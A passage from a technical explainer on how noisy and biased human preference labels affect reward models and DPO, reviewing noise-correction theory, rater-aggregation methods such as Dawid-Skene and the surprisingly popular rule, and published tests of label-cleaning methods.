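They also show that a reversed explanation, about as complex as the true one, fits the same behaviour. In it, the person wants the opposite of what they really want, but their planner pursues the opposite of its goals. The reliability weights of Luo and colleagues have a similar symmetry, because reversing every preference in the model and replacing each weight w with 1 − w leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Luo and colleagues avoid the reversed solution by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats the labels as correct.

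Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, and cannot get them from observation alone.

The weakest step is the claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account must specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as one. This shows that the true explanation is complex, but it might still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is also complex. In that case, the absurd explanations would be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the true one. They also acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language used to measure length.

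The same argument may also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists split events into laws and starting conditions, but one could equally propose a law that lists everything that happens. A possible reply is that physicists mainly want to predict events, so any split that predicts them will do, whereas someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences needs the right split.

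*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* considers a more practical objection, that the result seems to matter little because what other people want is usually obvious. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can read each other because they share assumptions about what is normal to want. If an observer asks people what they want, their answers are still behaviour, and the observer has to decide when to believe them.

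For preference labels, the argument holds without the disputed conjecture. Suppose favoring simple explanations correctly identifies that the labels reward accuracy and length. It still doesn't show which is the bias, because "raters want accuracy and are distracted by length" and "raters want length and are distracted by accuracy" have the same parts and are about equally simple. Most people would immediately reject the second explanation, but they would be relying on what they know about people. The simplest explanation may be that raters want both and there is no bias, which is what an ordinary reward model assumes.

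### When is the majority wrong?

Although the labels can't reveal a shared bias, they can still lead to the right ranking if the bias is weak enough. The equation for the recorded share q, with p as the share of careful raters who prefer A, can be rearranged as

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε(x)) × (p − ½).

If the flip rate ε(x) is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε(x) is positive, so q and p fall on the same side of one half and the majority label is right. If ε(x) is above one half, they fall on opposite sides. For a pair with p = 0.9:

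| Flip rate ε(x) | Share of labels for A | Log-odds for A | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | Right |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | Right |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.32 | Wrong |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | −1.05 | Wrong |

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the general version, in which the flip rate may vary from input to input in any way as long as it stays below one half. The best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the true ones, so a flexible enough model with enough data learns the right answers without any cleaning. It approaches them more slowly, though, because its excess error on true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2ε) times its excess error on noisy ones, where ε is the highest flip rate anywhere in the data. This factor is 50 when ε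 is 0.49.

This result covers the tired raters who guess on hard pairs, but it guarantees only the choice of the better answer. The score gaps still shrink by different amounts. Take two pairs on which 90% of careful raters would prefer A, one with a flip rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.4. The recorded log-odds are 1.52 and 0.32, so a reward model would treat A's advantage as almost five times as large in the first pair. Menon and colleagues show that one half is the only cutoff that stays correct when the flip rates are unknown. To keep only pairs on which at least 80% of careful raters agree, a developer would need a cutoff of 80% of the recorded labels if there are no errors, but 68% if the flip rate is 0.2.

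Uneven shrinking can reverse a ranking even when most labels for every pair are right, because a reward model has to summarise many comparisons in one score per answer. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. With one choice of numbers, A beats B and C in 60% of comparisons each, while B beats C in 88%. Flip rates of about 38% for A against B, 40% for A against C and 2% for B against C could produce these figures. If each pair gets 100 labels, A wins 120 comparisons in total and B wins 128. The Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by total wins when every pair has the same number of labels, so it puts B above A. Menon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a model that can fit each pair freely.

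When the error rate is above one half, more data only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that if the majority label may be wrong on 30% of inputs, as in the example with 1,000 comparisons, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below 15 percentage points. In that example, a method that picks the longer answer is right on all 300 disputed pairs under one explanation and wrong on all of them under the other. Tossing a coin is wrong on half of them on average under either explanation, which is 15% of the total. Zhu and colleagues also show that training on the noisy labels as if they were clean comes close to the best possible guarantee.

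Confident learning with the classes "longer" and "shorter" did better than this limit, even though the flip rate on the 300 pairs was 0.8, because it assumed that the same two error rates applied to all 1,000 pairs. The limit applies only to methods that do not make this assumption. When error rates differ by class, Menon and colleagues require only that the two rates sum to less than 1 on every input, and here they sum to 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9.

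The majority is wrong when the worse answer's extra bonus is larger than the better answer's true lead in reward, so a shared bias reverses the closest comparisons first. The six-point lean in hh-rlhf, even if none of it is deserved, reverses only pairs that careful raters would split more evenly than 56 to 44. The 19-point advantage of headings, lists and bold type on Chatbot Arena would be enough to reverse pairs that they would split as unevenly as 69 to 31. Factual errors that raters don't notice are the most worrying cases, because if raters can't see the true lead at all, even a small bonus for a confident tone makes the majority wrong.

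## Does asking several raters help?

Extra raters cancel out random errors, but they make a shared bias look more certain. Methods that estimate each rater's accuracy from several labels per pair have a related weakness, because they base the estimate on how well raters agree with one another. One rule can overturn a wrong majority, but it requires raters to also predict how everyone else will answer.

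### Majority voting

Suppose five raters judge a pair independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens 94% of the time. If each is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time.

The example with 1,000 comparisons contains both situations. Raters are right 90% of the time on the 700 pairs whose longer answer is better, and 20% of the time on the other 300.

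| Raters per pair | Majority right, out of 700 | Majority right, out of 300 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 680 | 31 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 694 | 17 | 71.1% |
| 15 | 700 | 1 | 70.1% |

Accuracy rises by two points and then slips back, because after the first few raters, few random errors remain among the 700 pairs, while each extra rater removes more of the correct verdicts among the 300. A developer who collects 15 labels per pair and keeps only the majority has almost no evidence left that raters ever preferred a shorter answer. HelpSteer3 averages the three ratings that agree most, which carries a similar risk because it leaves out the dissenting ratings.

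### Correlated errors

When raters tend to be wrong on the same pairs, each new rater adds less information. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, credit this kind of calculation to Kish's work of 1965. The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the raters' average error. With ρ = 0.25, five raters are worth 2.5 and twenty are worth about 3.5. No number of raters is worth more than 1/ρ, which is 4 here.

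In the example, two raters who never meet are both wrong on 20% of the pairs. If their errors were independent and the overall error rate were the same, they would both be wrong on only 10%. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.48, which makes five raters equivalent to 1.7 independent raters, and any number of raters equivalent to at most 2.1.

But a high correlation between judges' errors does not prove bias. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges who guess on the hardest 30% of questions and are always right on the rest. They are both right on 77.5% of questions, compared with 72% if their errors were independent. Their errors have a correlation of 0.41, nearly as high as in the length example, even though neither judge is biased.

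Measuring ρ also requires knowing the right answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 for ten language models judging 1,133 preference pairs, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

### Judging raters by their agreement

Some raters are better than others, so it makes sense to give their votes more weight. The difficulty is finding out who they are when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several observers may describe the same patient differently. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software version for crowdsourced labels, alternates between two steps:

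1. Estimate how likely each answer is to be the true one, given the votes and the current estimate of each rater's error rates.
2. Re-estimate each rater's error rates by comparing that rater's votes with these probabilities.

The procedure usually starts from the share of votes each answer received and stops when the estimates settle.

It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Take three raters who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent once the true label is given. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

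0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

By the same calculation, the first and third agree 66% of the time, and the second and third 62%. Now write d for twice a rater's accuracy minus 1. For any two raters, twice their agreement minus 1 equals the product of their d values, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first rater's d therefore satisfies

d² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

which gives d = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%.

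But d = −0.8 also solves the equation. Raters who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often. Starting from the vote shares steers the procedure toward the solution in which most raters are right. The guide to the statistics software Stan suggests a prior that favours correct labels, which makes the same assumption. For two classes, the mean accuracy under this prior is about 83%.

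The calculation also fails if the raters' errors are not independent once the true label is given. To see how, suppose five people label all 1,000 pairs. Four have the length bias described above, and the fifth is right on 95% of pairs of either kind. Running the two steps until they settle gives these estimates:

| | True accuracy | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four biased raters | 69% | 87% |
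| The careful rater | 95% | 71% |

The model has one set of error rates per rater, so it cannot represent a mistake that four people make on the same kind of pair. Under the model, their agreement can only mean that they are accurate, which makes the careful rater look unreliable. On the 300 pairs whose shorter answer is better, the model picks the right answer 52 times, no more than a majority vote does, whereas the careful rater alone would be right on 285.

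Ai and colleagues tested a similar situation, using 13,886 multiple-choice exam questions on which at least two of four language models had chosen the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17% of them. Their method, which also estimates each model's accuracy from agreement, was right on 25%. Selecting questions this way partly explains the low scores, but weighting the models recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

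### What three labels per pair can identify

A model could instead allow the error rates to differ from one kind of pair to another, as the transition matrix T(x) does. One label per pair is too few to identify T(x). Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that three are both necessary and sufficient, provided that

- the labels are independent once the item and its true label are given, and all follow the same T(x)
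- each label is informative, which for two classes means that the chance of recording "first" is not the same under both true labels.

Counting unknowns shows why the number is three. With two classes there are two error rates, plus the share of items that truly belong to the first class. Two labels per item yield only two independent facts, such as how often both say "first" and how often they differ. A third label adds the missing one. (If the answers appear in random order and raters respond only to content, one flip rate is the only unknown, and two labels are enough.)

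Even with the theorem, someone has to assume that raters are mostly right, which matters a great deal for shared bias. Liu and colleagues define T(x) as identifiable "up to label permutation", meaning that the data can't rule out that the two classes are swapped. Their condition on informative labels doesn't rule this out either, because a label that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time.

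In the example, suppose a developer has sorted the pairs into the two groups by content and collected three labels on each pair. The developer must pool votes across pairs because a single pair provides only one set of three votes.

| Group | All three labels agree | Accuracies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 700 pairs, longer answer better | 73% | 90% or 10% |
| 300 pairs, shorter answer better | 52% | 80% or 20% |

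The developer has to choose between the two accuracies separately for each group. Assuming that raters are mostly right gives the correct accuracy for the 700 pairs and the wrong one for the 300. Within each group the raters' errors are independent, so splitting the data removes the original source of the Dawid-Skene model's error, which was its false assumption of independence. The bias now causes an error because the assumption that most raters are right is false for the 300 pairs.

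If some dependence remains within a group, three labels may not even narrow the choice to two. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves this for items that carry several tags at once. Three noisy tags do not identify a tag's error rates when two of the other noisy tags are still related after that tag's true value is known.

### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

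Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have long dealt with examiners who mark too harshly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of their standard tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to scores of AI answers. For each step up the rating scale, such as from 5 to 6, it assumes that

log-odds of the higher score = quality of the answer − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − that rater's threshold for the step.

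The thresholds capture how a rater uses the scale. Someone who avoids the extremes has widely spread thresholds, so they give a 7 only to very good answers and a 1 only to very bad ones. Estimating these differences between raters requires their assignments to overlap. If two groups rate none of the same material, we can't tell whether one group is harsher or received worse answers.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters, who scored news summaries from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries.

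Correcting for rater severity matters when different people score the two answers in a pair, because a 5 from a harsh rater may indicate a better answer than a 6 from a lenient one. When one rater compares both answers, that rater's severity applies to both and cancels out.

Severity here is always relative to the other raters, because adding one point to every rater's severity and one point to every answer's quality leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. For the same reason, a length bonus that all raters share looks like quality. Giving each rater a separate length bonus, as BA-DPO does, would show only how far each rater's bonus is from the average.

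### The surprisingly popular answer

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people asked whether the capital is Philadelphia, a large and famous city in the state, say yes. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to get the right answer from the same crowd. People also predict how others will vote, and the method chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and even those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outvoted, so the average prediction for "yes" is higher than the actual vote and the method chooses "no".

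The rule carries over to a biased comparison if the dissenters know what the majority has missed. Suppose 80% of raters choose a longer, worse answer and expect 90% of people to do the same. The other 20% have noticed that the longer answer repeats itself, and predict that 80% will be fooled. The average prediction for the longer answer is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88.

The longer answer gets 80% of the votes, less than predicted, so the rule picks the shorter one. If the dissenters instead think the repetition is obvious and expect only 10% of raters to choose the longer answer, the average prediction drops to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. The longer answer's 80% exceeds that, so the rule keeps the majority's wrong choice.

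Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for any question with two possible answers, given an unlimited number of ideal respondents. These respondents know how the vote would split if either answer were true, but not which one is true. They receive their evidence independently, reason correctly from it, and don't all vote for the right answer. Real raters could all overestimate how many people will side with the majority, and the rule can then overturn a majority that is right. If the available evidence is misleading, the rule may return the wrong answer that the evidence supports.

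Asking raters how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues show that even with ideal respondents, the same votes and confidence levels can arise whichever answer is correct.

Across 490 items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On state capitals it made 48% fewer. In another test, gallery managers and other art professionals judged whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but the majority said yes only 10% of the time. Most of them reasonably assumed that expensive art is rare, and voting counted that assumption once per person. The rule removed this bias by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, for a verdict of "expensive".

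The gain was smaller, 14%, on general knowledge questions, the only test that used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. On 81% of those questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the predictions gave little information for the rule to use. Preference raters are often crowdworkers too, and they would probably find it no easier to predict how strangers will compare two chatbot answers.

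Ai and colleagues tried a version of the surprisingly popular rule on 56,380 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, with language models as the voters, and compared the results with the dataset's GPT-4 labels. With four strong models, majority voting matched 72.2% of the labels, the surprisingly popular rule 72.3%, Dawid-Skene 73.1% and their own best method 73.7%. The surprisingly popular rule beat majority voting in 15 of 16 combinations of four models, by up to about 3 points. Majority voting picks at random when the four voters tie, so better tie-breaking may explain much of the gain.

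In this test, Ai and colleagues calculated the predictions from how often each model's answers had matched the others' across the dataset, instead of asking the models for them. This makes the method easier to run, but it drops the second question, which supplied the only information in the original rule that the votes don't already contain. Without that information, the rule can't distinguish a shared bias from a real preference.

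## What have tests on preference data found?

Noise-cleaning methods can greatly improve models trained on preference data when researchers have added the errors themselves. But the added errors in the main tests do not favour any type of answer, so the results are weak evidence that the methods can correct biases that labellers share. On real labels, the gains are smaller and less consistent. Researchers also have to measure those gains using other models' judgments, because nobody knows the true preferences.

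### A separate flip rate for each pair

The most striking results come from flipping-aware DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues. It is forward correction with a flip rate that varies from pair to pair. If P is the model's probability that the recorded winner is truly better, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε(x))P + ε(x)(1 − P)].

A small logistic regression estimates ε(x) from the two answers' lengths, their log-probabilities under the chatbot, and their implied DPO scores. For each measure, it uses the two answers' average and absolute difference. The idea is that raters make more mistakes when answers are long or hard to follow, or when neither is clearly better.

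This loss gives less influence to labels that conflict with the model's predictions. If the model gives the recorded winner only a 10% chance of being better, ordinary DPO pushes the scores toward the label with a weight of 0.90. Flipping-aware DPO uses a weight of 0.21 when the flip rate ε(x) is 0.2. The weight falls to zero at a flip rate of one half, and above that the push reverses, so a label for A counts as evidence for B.

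Training begins with a warm-up that fits the flip rates using what the chatbot has learned early on, then alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the chatbot. The warm-up relies on networks' tendency to learn general patterns before exceptions. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it.

Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, after dropping pairs with nearly equal scores. To simulate errors, they built a second logistic regression on the same kinds of features, starting from random weights. They adjusted the weights until a chosen share of pairs had a computed flip probability of at least 0.8, then reversed the labels of all those pairs and no others. To make the task harder, they let their method use only the length features.

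| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

*Share of unaltered UltraFeedback test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked correctly. Figures from Xu and colleagues.*

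With 40% of labels flipped, the other methods were close to guessing, while flipping-aware DPO did about as well as it had with far fewer flips. The gap was similar on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where DPO scored 65.0% and flipping-aware DPO scored 78.9%.

The quality of the Pythia model's own answers changed less. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared them with the starting model's answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, the DPO version won 64% of these comparisons and the flipping-aware version won 70%. The difference was much larger on a second dataset, HH_Golden, where the DPO version won 27% and the flipping-aware version won 79%.

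### Why the method could find the flips

These flips are harder to deal with than random ones, because a model can learn them. If ordinary DPO learned to rank the flipped kind of pair backwards and the rest as usual, its accuracy at 40% flips would be

0.6 × 0.682 + 0.4 × 0.318 = 0.536.

The actual figure was 51.9%. On HH_Golden, the same calculation gives 59.8%, and DPO scored 58.6%. So ordinary DPO probably learned the errors as a pattern. Robust DPO could not prevent this because it assumes the same flip rate for every pair.

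Flipping-aware DPO recovers the right ranking even though every label in the flipped pairs is wrong, because those labels conflict with the rest of the data. For example, three answers to one prompt might be 100, 200 and 300 words long, with shorter answers being better. If an error reverses the label whenever the lengths differ by more than 150 words, the labels favour the 100-word answer over the 200-word one, the 200-word answer over the 300-word one, and the 300-word answer over the 100-word one. No three scores can produce that cycle. The method can remove the conflict by assigning a high flip rate to pairs with very different lengths.

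In a real dataset, most answers appear in only a few pairs, so the conflict usually arises between similar answers. Scores learned from the 60% of pairs with unaltered labels predict the opposite of the labels on the other 40%. With a flip rate, the network only has to adjust a few weights to fit those pairs, instead of learning a second, reversed standard of quality for them.

Now suppose that raters like length so much that the longer answer always wins. The 300-word answer beats both others, and the 200-word answer beats the 100-word one. Scores of 3, 2 and 1, from longest to shortest, fit these labels with a flip rate of zero. A shared bias like this amounts to giving each answer a simple score, so the labels contain no conflicts that could reveal it.

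The features used in the experiment also prevent it from simulating a directional error. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two answers swap places, since the order in a pair is arbitrary. For example, a 100-word answer and a 300-word answer differ by 200 words whichever is better. The simulated flips can therefore concentrate on pairs with very different lengths, but the rule that produces them does not favour the longer or the shorter answer.

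A more flexible flip rate would not be enough either. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, raters chose the longer answer in 90% of one group of 700 pairs and in 80% of another group of 300. Suppose flipping-aware DPO could estimate a separate flip rate for each group. At least three explanations would then have exactly the same loss:

| Explanation | Flip rate in the 700 pairs | Flip rate in the 300 pairs | Longer answer ranked higher in |
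|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, honest disagreement | 0 | 0 | all 1,000 |
| Random errors only | 0.1 | 0.2 | all 1,000 |
| Random errors and a length bias | 0.1 | 0.8 | 700 |

Training that starts from an ordinary fit already predicts the 90% and the 80%, so nothing pushes it toward the third explanation.

Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates converge quickly to the true flip rates if the model already predicts the true preferences. They also prove that the loss leads to the true preferences if the flip rates are accurate. Each theorem therefore assumes the other's conclusion. In the experiment, conflicts between labels help the method overcome this circularity, but a shared bias doesn't produce such conflicts.

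Only the first row of the results table has no simulated errors. In that row, flipping-aware DPO beat DPO by almost five points in accuracy, although it won no more often when DeepSeek-V3 compared written answers. The accuracy gain may come from correcting some of GPT-4's random errors. But GPT-4 also supplied the test labels, so any bias in its judgments would count as correct.

### Noise that sounds systematic

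Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested what they call systematic shift noise, which sounds closer to a shared bias. They trained reward models on graded comparisons from HelpSteer2, which run from −3 (one answer is much worse) to +3 (it is much better). Their model predicts the grade by comparing the gap between the two answers' scores with cutoffs learned from the data.

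The noise is meant to represent raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but the experiment moves each affected label one step up or down with equal probability. Except at the ends of the scale, these shifts average out to zero. A single step also never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

As expected, the noise did little harm. The model scored 0.843 with the original labels on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and 0.846 after every label had moved. Replacing labels with random grades did much more harm. The score fell to 0.757 when half the labels were replaced and to 0.532, close to guessing, when all of them were.

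Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned cutoffs absorb systematic biases. That is plausible for raters who exaggerate every preference, since wider cutoffs would compensate. But the cutoffs do not absorb a length bias, because they are the same for every pair, while a length bonus raises the gap when the first answer is longer and lowers it when the second one is.

Another simulation makes errors more common on close calls, as one would expect from tired raters. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, collect a different type of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger. For example, a rater might say that A beats B by more than C beats D. In the simulation, such a label is right with probability

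σ((stronger margin − weaker margin) / τ),

where a margin is the score gap between the two answers in a pair. A higher τ means more errors, especially when the two margins are similar.

Raising τ from 1 to 16 did not reduce accuracy, and for one version of the method accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3%. Yet at τ = 16 these labels would be little better than random. If the margins come from UltraFeedback's scores, which run from 1 to 10, two margins can differ by at most 9, and even at that difference the label would be wrong 36% of the time.

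The likely reason for this robustness is that the noise does not change the ordinary preference labels. It can change whether A's win over B counts as stronger than C's win over D, but A still beats B and C still beats D, so training raises the correct winner's score in each pair. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the noise also acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.

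None of these simulations includes raters who favour one kind of content. Simulating this bias would take only a small change, such as adding a bonus to the longer answer's score before generating the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. The biased labeller in *ABC-Align* works in a similar way.

### Discarding labels that conflict with similar answers

The widest comparison of noise-cleaning methods on this kind of data uses ratings of single answers. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their method, SelectiveRM, with sixteen baselines, including plain training.

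SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to match two sets of items at the lowest total cost. It matches recorded labels with the model's predictions, which may be predictions for other answers. The cost of a match is

distance between the two answers + loss of the prediction on the label.

The distance comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each answer's content. If the model gives a group of similar answers a 90% chance of being good, matching a "good" label with one of these predictions adds a loss of 0.11, while matching a "bad" label adds 2.30. A label therefore adds more loss if it conflicts with the predictions for similar answers.

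Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ and leaves out those that match worst, so they have no effect on that training step. To choose κ, Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning. If Cleanlab flags 20% of the labels, κ is 0.8.

They tested the method on the datasets HelpSteer (human ratings of helpfulness), UltraFeedback, and PKU-SafeRLHF (ratings of how harmful an answer is). They turned the ratings into two classes and flipped some of the training labels. The results are in R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average.

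| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Transition matrix that varies smoothly with the input | 0.175 | 0.428 | 0.712 |
| Best of the sixteen baselines | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

*R² on test labels, from Pan and colleagues.*

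Every cleaning method beat plain training on all three datasets, so the older techniques carry over from images to text. The gains vary widely. SelectiveRM more than triples R² on HelpSteer but raises it by only 0.066 on UltraFeedback.

Both parts of SelectiveRM, comparing similar answers and dropping labels that fit poorly, contribute to its performance. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.259 with only the first part and 0.279 with only the second.

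The benefit shrinks further when the reward model is used to train a chatbot. On HarmBench, a collection of requests meant to provoke harmful answers, one chatbot's safety score rose from 0.727 with plain training to 0.745 with SelectiveRM, and another's rose from 0.953 to 0.965. DeepSeek-V3 classified the responses as safe or unsafe.

Pan and colleagues describe the simulated noise as input-dependent, but they specify it with two flip rates, one for each class. In the main test, both rates were 20%. They also tried unequal rates of 10% and 20%, which resemble raters who are generally too harsh or too lenient, and R² on HelpSteer stayed between 0.317 and 0.334. Unequal rates make errors more common in one direction between the classes, but they do not simulate raters who favour long or confident answers.

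SelectiveRM's main weakness is its assumption that correct labels are more consistent with the labels on similar answers than wrong ones are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail in "adversarial scenarios where noise patterns mimic systematic clean correlations". It can also fail without an adversary. If most raters mark confident answers as good, a confident false answer labelled "good" will agree with the labels on similar answers, so the method will keep it. The method is more likely to discard the rare label that marks such an answer as bad.

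The similarity measure may also contain the bias. In the main test, Pan and colleagues take the embeddings from an existing reward model, which they keep fixed during training. If that model already rewards a confident tone, it may give two confident answers similar embeddings even when only one is true.

### When is a dataset clean enough to test on?

Before researchers can add errors to a dataset, they need labels that they can treat as correct. Pan and colleagues chose theirs with the help of Cleanlab, which gave very different results for different datasets:

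| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged by Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

*Figures from Pan and colleagues.*

They treat the first three as reliable because Cleanlab flags few of their labels. But Cleanlab looks for labels that a model trained on the same data fails to predict, so a low share of flagged labels shows only that the labels are predictable. A dataset in which every rater always preferred the longer answer would get almost no flags.

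The high shares are also hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 examples for HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 pairs, so they seem to have split each comparison into two examples, one labeled good and the other bad. If so, the label records only which answer won, and a decent answer that lost to an excellent one counts as bad. A model given one answer at a time will predict a different label for many of these examples even if the rater made no mistake. The gap between 3.6% and 39.0% may reflect the type of data as much as the quality of the raters.

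A model can flag few labels and still explain them poorly. With only 5% of HelpSteer's training labels flipped, SelectiveRM reached an R² of 0.376 on the supposedly clean test labels, so most of their variation was either random or due to something the model had not learned.

### Cleaning real preference labels

The obvious alternative is to clean real labels without adding any errors. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, did this with thirteen methods on four preference datasets, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods find suspicious data in four main ways:

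- **A language model as judge.** GPT-4o scores both answers and flags the label if the rejected answer scores higher.
- **Reward gap.** Eight reward models train on the dataset itself. The method flags the labels for which the chosen answer has the smallest average lead, or the largest deficit.
- **A committee.** Six public reward models vote on each label. One version flags it if most of them prefer the rejected answer, the other only if all of them do.
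- **Rules of thumb.** These look at the text itself, for example by keeping the prompts that cover the most topics, or by measuring how much a prompt helps to predict the answer.

Most of them come in two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that reverses their labels.

For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B on the chosen answers and then applied DPO. To evaluate the resulting chatbot, they scored its answers with a separate reward model and used GPT-4o to compare them with answers from a chatbot trained on the uncleaned data.

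| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
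| Prompts with the most topics | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

*Average reward of the trained chatbot's answers for selected methods, from Yeh and Li.*

Removing labels usually worked better than reversing them. Five of the methods come in both versions, and removal had the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. One reason is that reversing a correct label creates an error, while removing it only loses information. Yeh and Li found another reason when they read 50 flagged pairs and 50 retained ones from HelpSteer2. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is likely to be much good, so reversing the label does not help.

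The reward-gap method is the closest to the techniques in the earlier sections. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap, so flagging the pairs with the smallest gaps is the same as flagging those with the highest losses. Removing the flagged pairs raised the average reward modestly on three datasets, by 0.03 to 0.33, and lowered it on UltraFeedback. These figures favour the method, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the data and reported the best result.

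Robust DPO had a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, for instance 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH. A badly chosen flip rate could explain part of this gap. Still, the result suggests that a correction with good theoretical properties may not help with real labels.

The committee, with removal by majority vote, gave the highest average reward on every dataset. Yeh and Li then repeated the test with seven other training algorithms. Across all eight, including DPO, the committee raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With four other base models, it did so in 11 of 16 cases.

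The committee also includes models trained on other data, which the reward-gap method lacks. These models may not share a bias peculiar to one dataset's raters, and if they don't, they can outvote those raters. If most human raters or most reward models share the bias, the committee's votes will reflect it too.

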